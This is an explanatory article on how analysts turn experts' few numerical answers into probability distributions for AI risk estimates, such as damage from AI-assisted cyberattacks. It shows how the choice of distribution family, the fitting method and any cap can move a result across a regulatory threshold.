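# Reporting expert-based AI risk estimates when the assumed probability distribution drives the result

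## What experts supply and what the analyst adds

An expert-based risk estimate is a figure for future harm that an analyst computes from experts' numbers. For artificial intelligence, the figure might be the amount of money companies lose to AI-assisted cyberattacks in a year, or the chance of an attack that kills many people. Analysts gather the experts' numbers by expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which people who know the subject give numerical judgements and state how uncertain they are. The nuclear power industry has estimated risk this way for decades, and several research groups now do the same for AI.

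An expert usually gives only two or three numbers for each uncertain quantity, but the calculation needs a probability for every value the quantity could take. So the analyst picks a distribution family, a formula for the shape of the whole curve, and adjusts it to match the expert's numbers. Experts rarely say which shape they have in mind, and the analyst's choice can move the final figure across a risk threshold, the level of estimated risk above which a developer or regulator has said it will act.

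### Why the numbers come from experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, contrasts AI risk modeling with flood insurance. Insurers can check their models against flood records, but AI risk modelers have no such records because the catastrophes they are trying to anticipate have not happened. Cybercrime is better documented, but public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, and sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did.

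Laboratory tests cannot stand in for the missing records. A benchmark can show that an AI system can write malware, but not how many criminals would use it or what their victims would lose. Capability scores are therefore an input to a risk model and never its output, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Someone has to estimate the rest by judgement. Public health researchers faced the same problem earlier. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes formal elicitation as one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

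Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no prior data to calibrate on, so expert judgements are also weak when data are thin.

Regulation has added to the demand for estimates. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them a voluntary route to compliance. Signatories of its safety chapter commit to "systemic risk modelling", which means specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise, and then to estimating the probability and severity of the harm. Their methods must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. The chapter prescribes no particular method. Signatories may express the result as a score,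 risk matrix or probability distribution, or in another adequate format, and the estimate may be wholly qualitative. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that where historical data are scarce or absent, assessors should estimate likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. Such bands seem to reflect fairly what anyone knows, but they don't help much when a threshold lies inside one. For example, an estimate of "between $100 million and $1 billion a year" doesn't show whether the risk exceeds $500 million, so an analyst who has to answer that question needs a distribution.

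### Distributions, averages and tails

A probability distribution gives the probability of each value, or range of values, that an uncertain quantity might take. Suppose an expert thinks ten damage figures for an attack, in millions of dollars, are equally likely: 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 2.3, 4, 10 and 60.

The median is the value with half of the probability on each side. Here it is $1 million, midway between the fifth and sixth figures. The mean, or expected value, is the average of all possible values weighted by their probabilities. The ten figures add up to $80 million, so the mean is $8 million, eight times the median. A quantile is the value that a quantity falls below with a stated probability. The median is one quantile, the 50th percentile, and a quantity has a 95% chance of falling below its 95th percentile. An exceedance probability is the chance that harm is greater than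 a stated level. Two of the ten figures are above $5 million, so the probability of exceeding $5 million is 20%.

If the largest figure were 600 instead of 60, the median would still be $1 million and the chance of exceeding $5 million would still be 20%, but the mean would rise from $8 million to $62 million. The tail of a distribution is the range of extreme outcomes beyond the values the analyst asked the expert about. Changing the tail can multiply the mean without altering any number the expert gave.

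Two kinds of uncertainty can produce such a spread. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about a fixed quantity. For example, a company may not know the average cost of an attack on its industry, and better records would reduce that uncertainty. Aleatory variability is the variation from one event to the next that would remain if every parameter were known. A company that knew the average exactly still couldn't tell whether the next attack would cost $10,000 or $10 million. Touzet and colleagues regard the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic. They trace it to the lack of historical data, outside researchers' limited access to the systems, and a training process that leaves even developers without a blueprint of how their systems work.

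An expert's probability is a statement of belief. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to spread probability over five levels of severity for each of 24 AI risks. The panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. The researchers caution that these figures are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the wording of the severity scale could move individual risks above or below 10%.

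### The risk equation

Most quantitative models of AI misuse multiply a few factors together:

annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

If 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts in a year, and one attempt in ten succeeds, the 100 successful attacks cost $100 million at an average of $1 million each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts by multiplying frequency, probability and harm. For misuse, it splits frequency into the number of actors and the attempts per actor, because AI may affect the two differently. AI can draw new people into crime, and it can speed up existing criminals. The companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uses the same four factors of actors, attempts, probability and harm.

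Breaking the risk into factors makes each question easier to answer. Murray and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI system to their experts by the hardest benchmark task it can solve, then ask what value a factor would take if attackers had that system. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. These answers, known as a three-point estimate, are all that the expert supplies.

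| Quantity | What the expert says | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A best guess, a range and a confidence | A distribution family; that the chosen type of attacker represents a wider group |
| Attempts per actor | The same | A distribution family |
| Probability of success | The same for each step of the attack, given that the earlier steps succeeded | A distribution family; that the model includes every route to success |
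| Damage per success | A best guess, a range and a confidence | A distribution family, and with it how bad the worst cases are |
| Annual damage | Nothing | That the equation is right; whether the factors rise and fall together |

The right-hand column is long partly because experts have little time. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the domain at risk. Asking them to draw a full curve for every factor would take even longer. Medicine has a similar mismatch. According to *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, models of the cost-effectiveness of treatments increasingly need distributions as inputs, while most of the literature on elicitation covers methods for getting single values.

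Some of the analyst's assumptions are easy to overlook. An expert's "best guess" might mean the most likely value (the mode), the median or the mean, and these differ widely when a few outcomes are very large. Murray and colleagues treat it as the mode. They then fit every factor with a distribution from the beta family, which always has a lowest and a highest possible value. For damage, the fitting procedure calculates the highest value, so the model limits harm to a maximum that no expert stated. They mention other families that would suit costs, including the lognormal, which has no maximum, but use the beta family throughout to keep the method simple and uniform.

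That is a defensible reason for a first attempt, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their three-point estimates describe uncertainty about an average and leave out the full spread of individual outcomes. The method probably underestimates the total risk when rare events cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling such risks separately.

The last row of the table has a separate problem. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more people will presumably attempt them, so two of the factors should rise together. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't measure this link.

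### The running example

A smaller case isolates the effect of the assumed shape. An analyst asks one expert for the average damage per successful AI-assisted attack over the coming year. The expert gives three quantiles:

- 5th percentile: $0.05 million
- median: $1 million
- 95th percentile: $20 million

The expert sees a one in twenty chance that the average damage is below $50,000, an even chance that it is above or below $1 million, and a one in twenty chance that it is above $20 million. Because the analyst asked for quantiles, they don't have to interpret a "best guess". The example treats the average as a fixed but unknown number, so the spread in the answers reflects epistemic uncertainty. It also fixes the number of successful attacks at 100, so damage is the only uncertain factor.

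In this hypothetical case, a regulator will tolerate expected annual damage of up to $500 million. Other industries have real numerical limits. Murray and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

With 100 attacks, the expected annual damage is 100 times the mean of the expert's distribution, so the risk reaches the threshold when that mean is $5 million. But the expert didn't give a mean. The three answers determine only how much probability lies in each of four ranges: 5% below $0.05 million, 45% from there to $1 million, 45% between $1 million and $20 million, and 5% above $20 million. They don't determine how the probability is spread within each range.

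The expert's answers do not determine the average of the values above $20 million, and this top range contributes one twentieth of that average to the overall mean. If the average is $30 million, the contribution is $1.5 million. If it is $100 million, the contribution is $5 million, which alone brings the risk to the threshold. The range between $1 million and $20 million also matters, because nearly half of the probability could lie close to either end. Many distributions therefore match all three answers exactly, some with an expected annual damage below $500 million and some above it, and no calculation from those answers alone can determine which distribution is right.

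### Expected harm, typical harm and catastrophe

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The regulator in the example asked about expected harm, which an insurer also needs to know to set a premium. Expected harm depends on the whole distribution, and each outcome counts in proportion to its size, so an assumption about very large and very unlikely losses can largely determine the result.

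A company planning for an ordinary year may care more about typical harm. If "typical" means the median, the expert has already put it at $1 million per attack, or $100 million for the year, and those figures hold under every distribution that matches the three quantiles. The analyst's choice of distribution family does matter if "typical" means the single most likely value, because the expert didn't say where the curve peaks.

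The chance of a catastrophe is an exceedance probability, and how much the distribution's shape affects it depends on the damage threshold that defines a catastrophe. Annual damage exceeds $2 billion when the average attack costs more than $20 million. The expert put the probability of that at 5%, so the choice of shape doesn't change it. For annual damage to exceed $10 billion, the average attack must cost more than $100 million. The expert's answers imply only that the probability of this is at most 5%, so any more exact figure in the results comes from the tail of the assumed distribution family.

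To estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a single attack, the analyst needs a second distribution for the aleatory variability between attacks, which the expert in the example has said nothing about. An average of $20 million per attack could come from 100 attacks of equal size, or from one attack that costs $2 billion and 99 that cost almost nothing.

In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, dangerous AI capabilities and competitive dynamics between developers or states have the same expected harm, measured as a mean severity of 3.49 on the five-point scale. But the panel's average probability of catastrophe is 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap may not be real, but comparing mean severity could not have detected a gap in either case. The researchers asked the experts for the probability of catastrophe directly. To calculate an expected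 loss in dollars, however, an analyst would have to add an assumption, because the top level of the scale covers any financial loss above $100 billion and the analyst would need to assume how far above that figure losses might go.

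## Turning a few answers into a distribution

The choice of curve depends first on how the questions are worded, because each kind of answer fixes a different feature of the distribution and the analyst must choose the rest.

### What each question fixes

Asking experts for the most likely value gives the mode, where the curve peaks, but not how much probability lies on either side. For a skewed quantity, the mode can be far from the median. One curve that matches the running example, with its median of $1 million, peaks at about $36,000. Plotting the same beliefs on a logarithmic scale moves the peak to $1 million. Two experts with the same beliefs could therefore give "most likely" values that differ by a factor of nearly 30.

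The median doesn't have this problem, because the odds of falling above or below it stay even on any scale. But it doesn't determine how the probability is spread on either side. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* illustrates the limits of a central estimate with two curves centred on 0.5, one narrow and the other almost flat. A decision-maker who saw only the 0.5 couldn't tell which curve it came from.

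When an expert gives bounds and a confidence level, the analyst also learns about the spread, but not how the probability outside the interval divides between the two ends. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that average damage per attack lies between $0.05 million and $20 million, and gives no median. If the analyst fits a lognormal distribution with 5% of the probability at each end, the mean is $5.3 million. With 1% below the interval and 9% above, the mean is $8.5 million, and with 9% below and 1% above, it is $1.7 million. At 100 attacks a year, expected annual damage ranges from $170 million to $850 million across these cases.

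The analyst can instead name a level and ask for the probability of exceeding it. This gives a point on the curve where a decision needs one, but experts can shift their estimates towards the level the analyst names. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, tested this on people attending his courses. He asked for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in the 2011 census, and the probability that they had more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both. They were not a proper random sample, but O'Hagan saw the same pattern in all but one of the ten courses. In SHELF, the elicitation protocol he uses, experts answer exceedance questions only at the group stage, when many numbers have already been mentioned.

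### The four-step question

The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "Investigate", "Discuss", "Estimate" and "Aggregate", has experts answer privately, discuss the anonymous results and then answer again. The analyst averages the second round. For a quantity such as damage, each expert gives four numbers in this order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best estimate
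4. their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

Experts give the bounds first so that they think about extremes before they settle on a best estimate. Murray and colleagues collect the same four numbers for their AI risk models.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, put 14 such questions about the Great Barrier Reef to 76 participants. Because each participant chose their own confidence level, the researchers had to convert every interval to a common 80% before comparing them. They multiplied the distance from the best estimate to each bound by 80% and divided it by the stated confidence:

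new upper bound = best estimate + (upper bound − best estimate) × 80% ÷ stated confidence

The lower bound works the same way, but downwards. *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* applies the same conversion to experts' figures for boats arriving from Indonesia and the number of dogs on each boat.

The conversion is unreliable for skewed quantities. If an expert gives a best estimate of $1 million, bounds of $0.2 million and $10 million, and 60% confidence, the formula puts the 80% bounds at minus $0.07 million and $13 million. Hemming and colleagues cut impossible values off at their limit, so the lower bound would become zero. Stretching the logarithms by the same proportion gives an upper bound of $22 million, and stretching them by the ratio for a normal curve gives $33 million. Hemming and colleagues used the converted intervals mainly to let participants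 compare answers, and in their experience other methods made little difference to the discussion. A risk model is more sensitive to the upper bound. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, which reuses some of the reef data, describes the conversion as another layer of noise in an already noisy process.

A more basic limit, which Hemming and colleagues acknowledge, is that the four-step format doesn't define the best estimate as a mean, median or mode, and includes no question about how the remaining probability divides outside the bounds. They did not intend it to produce a probability distribution on its own, although further questions could supply what is missing. An analyst who fits a curve to four-step answers has to assume both. *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments* fills in some of this information with more questions. Its experts first gave limits they were 100% sure of, then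 narrower realistic bounds with a confidence level, and finally the most plausible value. The researchers treated that value as a mode because they had asked for "the most likely value".

### Why experts' intervals are too narrow

Experts' intervals miss the truth more often than they should. O'Hagan reports that in some studies as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. According to *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), 90% intervals typically contain the true value half the time or less.

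This is partly because people don't adjust the width of an interval much when the requested confidence changes. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport, a trip that a map service estimated at 33 minutes. One group first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and the other a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, as he says, but the result suggests that people asked for a 95% bound give a value they consider very unlikely to be exceeded. Anchoring probably contributes when people state a best guess first and then move too little from it. Some of the measured overconfidence may also be an artefact, because researchers tend to pick quiz questions with surprising answers.

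The four-step question deals with this by letting experts state their own confidence. An expert who is 60% confident in the interval that comes naturally to them can say so instead of pretending it is a 90% interval. Hemming and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overconfidence.

Overly narrow intervals matter a great deal when the distribution is skewed. If the running example's 90% interval, from $0.05 million to $20 million, deserved only 80% confidence, the lognormal mean would rise from $5.3 million to $15.4 million. At 65% confidence, it would be about $170 million. The analyst can't determine the right correction from the answers, because it depends on how well this expert judges intervals.

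There is generally little evidence for choosing one question format over another. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* finds that recommendations on almost every choice of method have little empirical support, but it advises asking about quantities that experts might observe directly. In a cyber model, that would favour asking about the cost of an attack rather than the parameter of a curve.

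### The common families

Each distribution family has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters. The common families differ most in whether they have a maximum and how quickly the probability falls at high values.

The uniform distribution makes every value between a minimum and a maximum equally likely. It suits a quantity with real limits when nothing else is known about it. A uniform distribution between $0.05 million and $20 million has a median near $10 million, which contradicts the expert in the running example. A log-uniform distribution instead spreads probability evenly across orders of magnitude, so a value between $0.1 million and $1 million is as likely as one between $1 million and $10 million. This makes more sense when the expert is unsure of the order of magnitude, but it still gives zero probability to values outside the limits.

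Triangular and PERT distributions both take a minimum, a mode and a maximum. The triangular joins them with straight lines, and its mean is the plain average of the three. PERT, named after a project-planning technique, uses a smooth curve that gives the mode four times the weight of either end:

triangular mean = (minimum + mode + maximum) ÷ 3

PERT mean = (minimum + 4 × mode + maximum) ÷ 6

Both distributions suit quantities with real limits, such as the duration of a task. But suppose the expert had given a minimum of $0.05 million, a mode of $1 million and a maximum of $20 million. The triangular mean would be $7.0 million ($702 million a year) and the PERT mean $4.0 million ($401 million a year). The hypothetical regulator's $500 million threshold lies between the two annual figures, and there is no basis in the expert's answers for choosing one distribution over the other.

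PERT is a special case of the beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parameters that set its shape. It can be flat, lean to one side or concentrate near both ends, which makes it a natural choice for an unknown probability of success. Analysts can rescale the beta distribution to cover other quantities, as Murray and colleagues do with damage, but they then need to justify the maximum.

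Gamma, lognormal and log-logistic distributions have no maximum and never go below zero. The gamma suits waiting times and rates of events, and its tail falls roughly exponentially. That is too fast for the running example. A gamma distribution that matches the median and the 95th percentile puts the 5th percentile at a few hundred dollars, where the expert said $50,000. (Gamma curves also fitted some answers poorly in a survey of AI researchers.)

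A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. This is approximately true of a product of many independent factors, so a lognormal is reasonable for damage that depends on the number of machines infected, the hours of downtime and the cost per hour. It also suits an expert who thinks in terms of "ten times more or ten times less". In a log-logistic distribution, the logarithm follows a similar bell curve with fatter tails. The chance of exceeding a high value then falls as a power of that value, which is appropriate if records of comparable harm show the same pattern. Without such records, the main reason to use a log-logistic is that its formula is easy to compute.

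Maximum-entropy methods choose the most spread-out distribution, as measured by entropy, that matches what the expert said, instead of assuming a shape in advance. If the expert gives only a minimum and a maximum, the result is the uniform distribution. If the expert gives only the mean of a positive quantity, the result is the exponential distribution. If the expert gives several quantiles as well as a minimum and a maximum, the result is a histogram that is flat between each pair of neighbouring values.

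The maximum-entropy distribution depends on the scale and the limits, although it sounds like the least presumptuous choice. With limits of zero and $100 million, the flat histogram for the running example has a mean of $8.0 million. If the analyst instead spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, from $10,000 to $100 million, the mean is $5.5 million. With no upper limit, there is no maximum-entropy distribution, because the analyst can always spread the top 5% of the probability further.

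### Two parameters and three answers

Analysts often ask experts for three quantiles and then fit a distribution family with only two parameters. In *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025) point out that the resulting fit can be imperfect, and that mathematical convenience or the available software often influences the choice of family.

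Their formulas show why the fit fails. Let Q(u) be the quantile for probability u, so that Q(0.95) is the 95th percentile. For many families of positive quantities, the logarithm of Q(u) has the form

ln Q(u) = μ + σ × S(u)

where S(u) is the standard shape of the family, μ shifts the curve along the scale and σ stretches it. Two quantiles, q₁ with probability p₁ and q₂ with probability p₂, determine both parameters:

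σ = (ln q₂ − ln q₁) ÷ (S(p₂) − S(p₁))

μ = ln q₁ − σ × S(p₁)

Nothing is then left to adjust to fit a third answer. In a family that is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, the median must be the geometric mean of the 5th and 95th percentiles. The running example meets this condition, since the square root of 0.05 × 20 is 1, but real experts' answers usually will not.

Suppose the 95th percentile had been $40 million, with the other two answers unchanged. No lognormal distribution matches all three. The result depends on which answer the analyst is willing to miss:

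| What the analyst matches | 5th percentile ($m) | Median ($m) | 95th percentile ($m) | Mean ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile and median | 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 5.3 |
| Median and 95th percentile | 0.025 | 1 | 40 | 12.4 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | 0.05 | 1.41 | 40 | 11.1 |
| All three, smallest squared errors in the logarithms | 0.045 | 1.26 | 36 | 9.9 |
| All three, smallest squared errors in the probabilities | 0.040 | 1.04 | 27 | 7.3 |

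For the last row, the analyst reads off the fitted curve's probability of falling below each of the expert's three values and compares these probabilities with 5%, 50% and 95%. The curve is steep near its median and flat in its tails, so a large error in the 95th percentile changes its probability only slightly. This method therefore keeps the median but lets the top answer drop from $40 million to $27 million. An analyst who instead minimises squared errors in dollars gets almost exactly the second row, because halving the lowest answer changes it by only $25,000.

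All five curves are lognormal and based on the same answers, yet the highest mean is more than twice the lowest. "We fitted a lognormal distribution" is therefore an incomplete description of a method. For a model of expected harm, failing to match the highest answer is usually the most serious error.

### Three exact fits

The running example is free of this problem, so any differences between its fits come from the family alone. The logarithms of the 5th and 95th percentiles, −2.996 and 2.996, are 5.991 apart. For the lognormal, S(u) is the quantile function of the standard normal curve, written Φ⁻¹(u), which is −1.645 at 5% and 1.645 at 95%. So σ is 5.991 ÷ 3.290, or 1.82. Since the median is $1 million, μ is zero. The same two lines of arithmetic give the log-uniform and log-logistic fits:

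| | Log-uniform | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| S(u) | u − ½ | Φ⁻¹(u) | ln(u ÷ (1 − u)) |
| σ | 6.657 | 1.821 | 1.017 |
| Possible values ($m) | 0.036 to 27.9 | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Formula for the mean | (max − min) ÷ ln(max ÷ min) | exp(μ + σ²/2) | exp(μ) × πσ ÷ sin(πσ) if σ is below 1 |
| Mean ($m) | 4.2 | 5.3 | Infinite |
| 99th percentile ($m) | 26 | 69 | 107 |
| Expected annual damage | $420 million | $525 million | Unbounded |

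All three curves pass through $0.05 million, $1 million and $20 million. With a threshold of $500 million, the risk is tolerable under the log-uniform fit and intolerable under the lognormal fit. The log-logistic fit gives no finite estimate to compare with the threshold.

Nearly all of the disagreement between the means comes from damages above $20 million. Damages below that level contribute $3.0 million to the log-uniform mean, $2.3 million to the lognormal mean and $2.1 million to the log-logistic mean. Damages above it contribute $1.2 million to the log-uniform mean and $3.0 million to the lognormal mean. The average damage within the top 5% is $24 million under the log-uniform fit and $60 million under the lognormal fit, and the expert was never asked about that average.

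### Asking about the tail and showing the curve

Further questions could help the analyst choose among the three curves. Perepolkin and colleagues suggest asking the expert for a quantile outside the original three and comparing it with the fitted one. If the expert's value is more extreme, the analyst moves to a family with a heavier tail. In the running example, the analyst could ask what value the average damage has only a 1% chance of exceeding. An answer near $26 million would favour the log-uniform curve, one near $70 million the lognormal, and one near $110 million the log-logistic.

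People are bad at judging extreme percentiles. If participants in the taxi exercise didn't distinguish 95% from "almost sure", an expert may not distinguish 95% from 99%. O'Hagan thinks it unwise to characterise uncertainty by 5th and 95th percentiles. He prefers asking experts for the median and quartiles, which divide the range into four equally likely parts, or the tertiles, which divide it into three.

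Quartiles are easier to judge, but they leave more of the tail to the analyst, so the choice of distribution family matters more. Suppose the expert had given the same median and the quartiles of the lognormal fit, $0.29 million and $3.4 million. A log-uniform distribution through those points has a mean of $2.4 million and a 99th percentile of $11 million. The lognormal figures stay at $5.3 million and $69 million. The log-logistic mean is still infinite, and its 99th percentile rises to $170 million. It seems sensible to ask for quartiles to fix the middle, and also to ask a tail question and the reasons behind the answer, so that the analyst can tell whether the expert has an actual scenario in mind.

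Showing the expert the fitted curve is a useful check. In 2014 O'Hagan led a workshop for the UK Department of Health in which five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. He first fitted a Student-t distribution, which is symmetric and bell-shaped with heavy tails. It didn't reflect the skew in their judgements, so he replaced it with a lognormal distribution shifted to start at −2%. O'Hagan pointed out that the new curve ruled out any fall of more than 2%. The experts thought this wasn't strictly realistic, but they accepted the curve because they considered such a fall unlikely enough to ignore.

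An expert can judge an implication like that without knowing formulas. For the log-uniform fit, the analyst would point out that average damage cannot exceed $27.9 million and ask whether a report of $30 million would have to be a mistake. An expert who would find that report surprising but believable has rejected the curve. The analyst should also show the mean, because someone comfortable with a median of $1 million may object to a mean five times as high. Discussing why is likely to improve the estimate.

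### Infinite means and caps

An infinite mean sounds like an arithmetical mistake, but it follows directly from the formula. The mean of any distribution is the area under Q(u) as u runs from 0 to 1. With a median of $1 million, the log-logistic quantile function is

Q(u) = (u ÷ (1 − u))^σ

When u is close to 1, the numerator hardly changes and Q(u) is roughly (1 − u)^−σ. For small ε, the area under that expression from u = 0 to u = 1 − ε is (1 − ε^(1−σ)) ÷ (1 − σ), provided σ is not 1. As ε shrinks, the area approaches a finite value if σ is below 1. If σ is above 1, the area grows without limit because ε^(1−σ) does. If σ is exactly 1, the area is ln(1/ε), which also grows without limit, though slowly.

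The tail probabilities lead to the same result. With σ at 1.017, a damage level ten times larger is about 9.6 times less likely to be exceeded. Damage grows slightly faster than its probability shrinks, so damage between $1 billion and $10 billion contributes slightly more to the mean than damage between $100 million and $1 billion, and the next tenfold band contributes still more.

In the running example, the expert's 95th percentile of $20 million is just high enough to make the log-logistic mean infinite. This happens when σ reaches 1, which puts the 95th percentile at 19 times the median. If the expert had kept the same median but said $18 million, with the 5th percentile adjusted to match, the mean would have been about $53 million. At $15 million it would have been $11.6 million. Few experts could justify choosing $20 million over $18 million, yet under this family that choice determines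 whether the estimate is infinite or finite.

Nobody believes the infinite figure literally, since an attack can't destroy more than there is. The obvious remedy is a cap. If the analyst treats every value above the cap as equal to it, the mean becomes finite:

| Cap on average damage per attack | Mean ($m) | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 4.8 | $477 million |
| $1 billion | 7.3 | $731 million |
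| $10 billion | 9.9 | $995 million |
| $1 trillion | 15.6 | $1.56 billion |

The estimate crosses the regulator's threshold when the cap is about $123 million, so whoever sets the cap decides whether the risk is tolerable. Raising the cap tenfold adds at least $250 million a year to the estimate. The estimate also depends on how the analyst treats values above the cap. Discarding them and rescaling the rest, instead of counting them at the cap, gives $374 million for the $100 million cap and $619 million for the $1 billion cap.

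A cap is still reasonable if independent evidence supports it, such as the total assets of the firms at risk or the contractual limit on an insurer's payout. It then belongs among the estimate's main inputs, next to the expert's answers. If the analyst chose the cap to make the calculation converge, the final figure mostly reflects that choice. The same concern applies to distribution families with a built-in maximum. For example, the log-uniform fit has a cap of $27.9 million, which the analyst obtained by extending a line through the expert's answers.

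### Can a flexible curve be neutral?

Quantile-parameterised distributions seem to let the analyst avoid choosing a distribution family. The expert's quantiles set the parameters, so the curve passes through every answer. Perepolkin (2023), in *Scientific methods for integrating expert knowledge in Bayesian models*, notes that fitting a conventional family introduces ambiguity about which distribution to choose, especially when it doesn't fit the answers exactly. An analyst could argue that a curve flexible enough to fit every answer adds no assumptions of its own.

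The best-known example is the metalog. It starts from the logistic distribution and lets the parameters vary with u:

Q(u) = a₁ + a₂L + a₃(u − ½)L + a₄(u − ½) + …, where L = ln(u ÷ (1 − u))

Each answer gives one linear equation in the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on, so three answers determine three terms and four determine four. Perepolkin and colleagues report that 10 to 15 terms can reproduce a distribution of almost any shape. The analyst has to check that the resulting curve never goes down as u rises, since a 10th percentile can't be lower than a 5th. In the running example, the three-term metalog through the answers fails this check because it goes down at the low end, so it isn't a valid distribution.

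For a quantity that can't be negative, the usual remedy is to apply the formula to the logarithm of the damage. This log-metalog works here, but because the answers are symmetric on the logarithmic scale, a₃ is zero and the distribution reduces to the log-logistic, with σ at 1.017 and an infinite mean. The Johnson quantile-parameterised distribution, another flexible family, takes three quantiles and a lower bound. With the same answers and a lower bound of zero, it reduces to the lognormal, with a mean of $5.3 million. Both methods are designed to match the expert's answers exactly, yet one gives an infinite estimate and the other gives $525 million a year.

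The difference arises because the metalog builds on the logistic curve and the Johnson distribution on the normal. Beyond the last answer, only that underlying curve determines how fast the probability falls. A flexible curve follows the answers closely within their range, which is an advantage when they are asymmetric, as in the example with a 95th percentile of $40 million. Outside that range, its shape is as much an assumption as that of any other family, and its exact fit can make this harder to notice.

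With more answers, the assumed part of the distribution starts further into the tail. Suppose the expert adds a 99th percentile of $69 million. The lognormal distribution already passes through that point, so its estimate stays at $525 million a year. A four-term log-metalog through all four answers now has a finite mean of about $6.1 million, which gives an estimate of roughly $610 million a year. The gap between the estimates falls from infinite to about 16%, and both exceed the threshold. But the added answer concerns a one-in-a-hundred event, and the expert may not distinguish 95% from 99%. Values above the 99th percentile also still contribute 31% of the lognormal mean.

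## Carrying the uncertainty through the model

A fitted curve covers only one input. The regulator in the running example wants to know about annual damage, which depends on several inputs. Most models have no formula that turns the input distributions into a distribution of the result, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which they draw a random value for each input, compute the result, and repeat this many thousands of times.

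### The Monte Carlo procedure

To show the method, the running example needs a second uncertain input. Suppose the expert is no longer sure that there will be exactly 100 successful attacks, and gives a 5th percentile of 27, a median of 80 and a 95th percentile of 240. A lognormal distribution matches these answers and has a mean of 100. Average damage per attack keeps its lognormal fit, with a median of $1 million and a mean of $5.3 million. The analyst then takes these steps:

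1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each input.
2. Convert each u into a value with that input's quantile function, Q(u). If u is 0.30 for attacks and 0.80 for damage, the values are 56 attacks and $4.6 million.
3. Put the values into the model, which here gives annual damage of about $260 million.
4. Record the result, go back to the first step, and repeat.
5. Summarise the results. Their average estimates expected damage, the middle one estimates the median, and the share above any level estimates the probability of exceeding it.

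The product of two lognormal quantities is also lognormal, so the exact answer is available as a check. Expected annual damage is $525 million, the median is $80 million, and there is a 17% chance that damage exceeds $500 million. Expected damage is the same as when the number of attacks was fixed at 100, because the mean number is still 100.

A simulation approximates these figures poorly when rare draws contribute much of the mean. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of expected damage is about $34 million, so chance alone can put the estimate on the wrong side of the $500 million threshold. Reducing the error to $5 million takes about half a million draws.

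Simulation can also hide an infinite mean, because the average of a finite number of draws is always finite. An analyst who used the log-logistic fit for damage would get an ordinary-looking answer, typically around $1 billion a year for 10,000 draws. More draws would tend to give higher answers, but an analyst who never varied the number of draws would not see this increase.

### Two levels of uncertainty

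The simulation above covers only epistemic uncertainty. A two-level simulation adds the aleatory variability between attacks and keeps it separate from the epistemic uncertainty. An outer loop draws values for the unknown parameters. For each draw, an inner loop holds those values fixed and simulates many years in which the individual events vary.

Suppose there are again 100 attacks a year, and the analyst assumes that individual attacks follow a lognormal distribution around the unknown average, with a σ of 2. The outer loop draws an average from the expert's distribution. The inner loop draws 100 attacks for each simulated year and counts the years with at least one attack that costs more than $1 billion. The answer depends heavily on the outer draw:

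| Average damage per attack | Chance of a $1 billion attack within a year |
|---|---|
| $0.05 million (5th percentile) | Practically zero |
| $1 million (median) | 0.04% |
| $20 million (95th percentile) | 14% |

Averaged over the expert's whole distribution, the chance is 2.8%. An analyst could get that figure from a single loop that draws a new average for each simulated year, and it is the right figure for a decision about one year. But the single loop loses the information in the table. A reader who sees only 2.8% cannot tell that the chance is probably far lower and possibly much higher, or that better records of average damage would help a lot in determining which.

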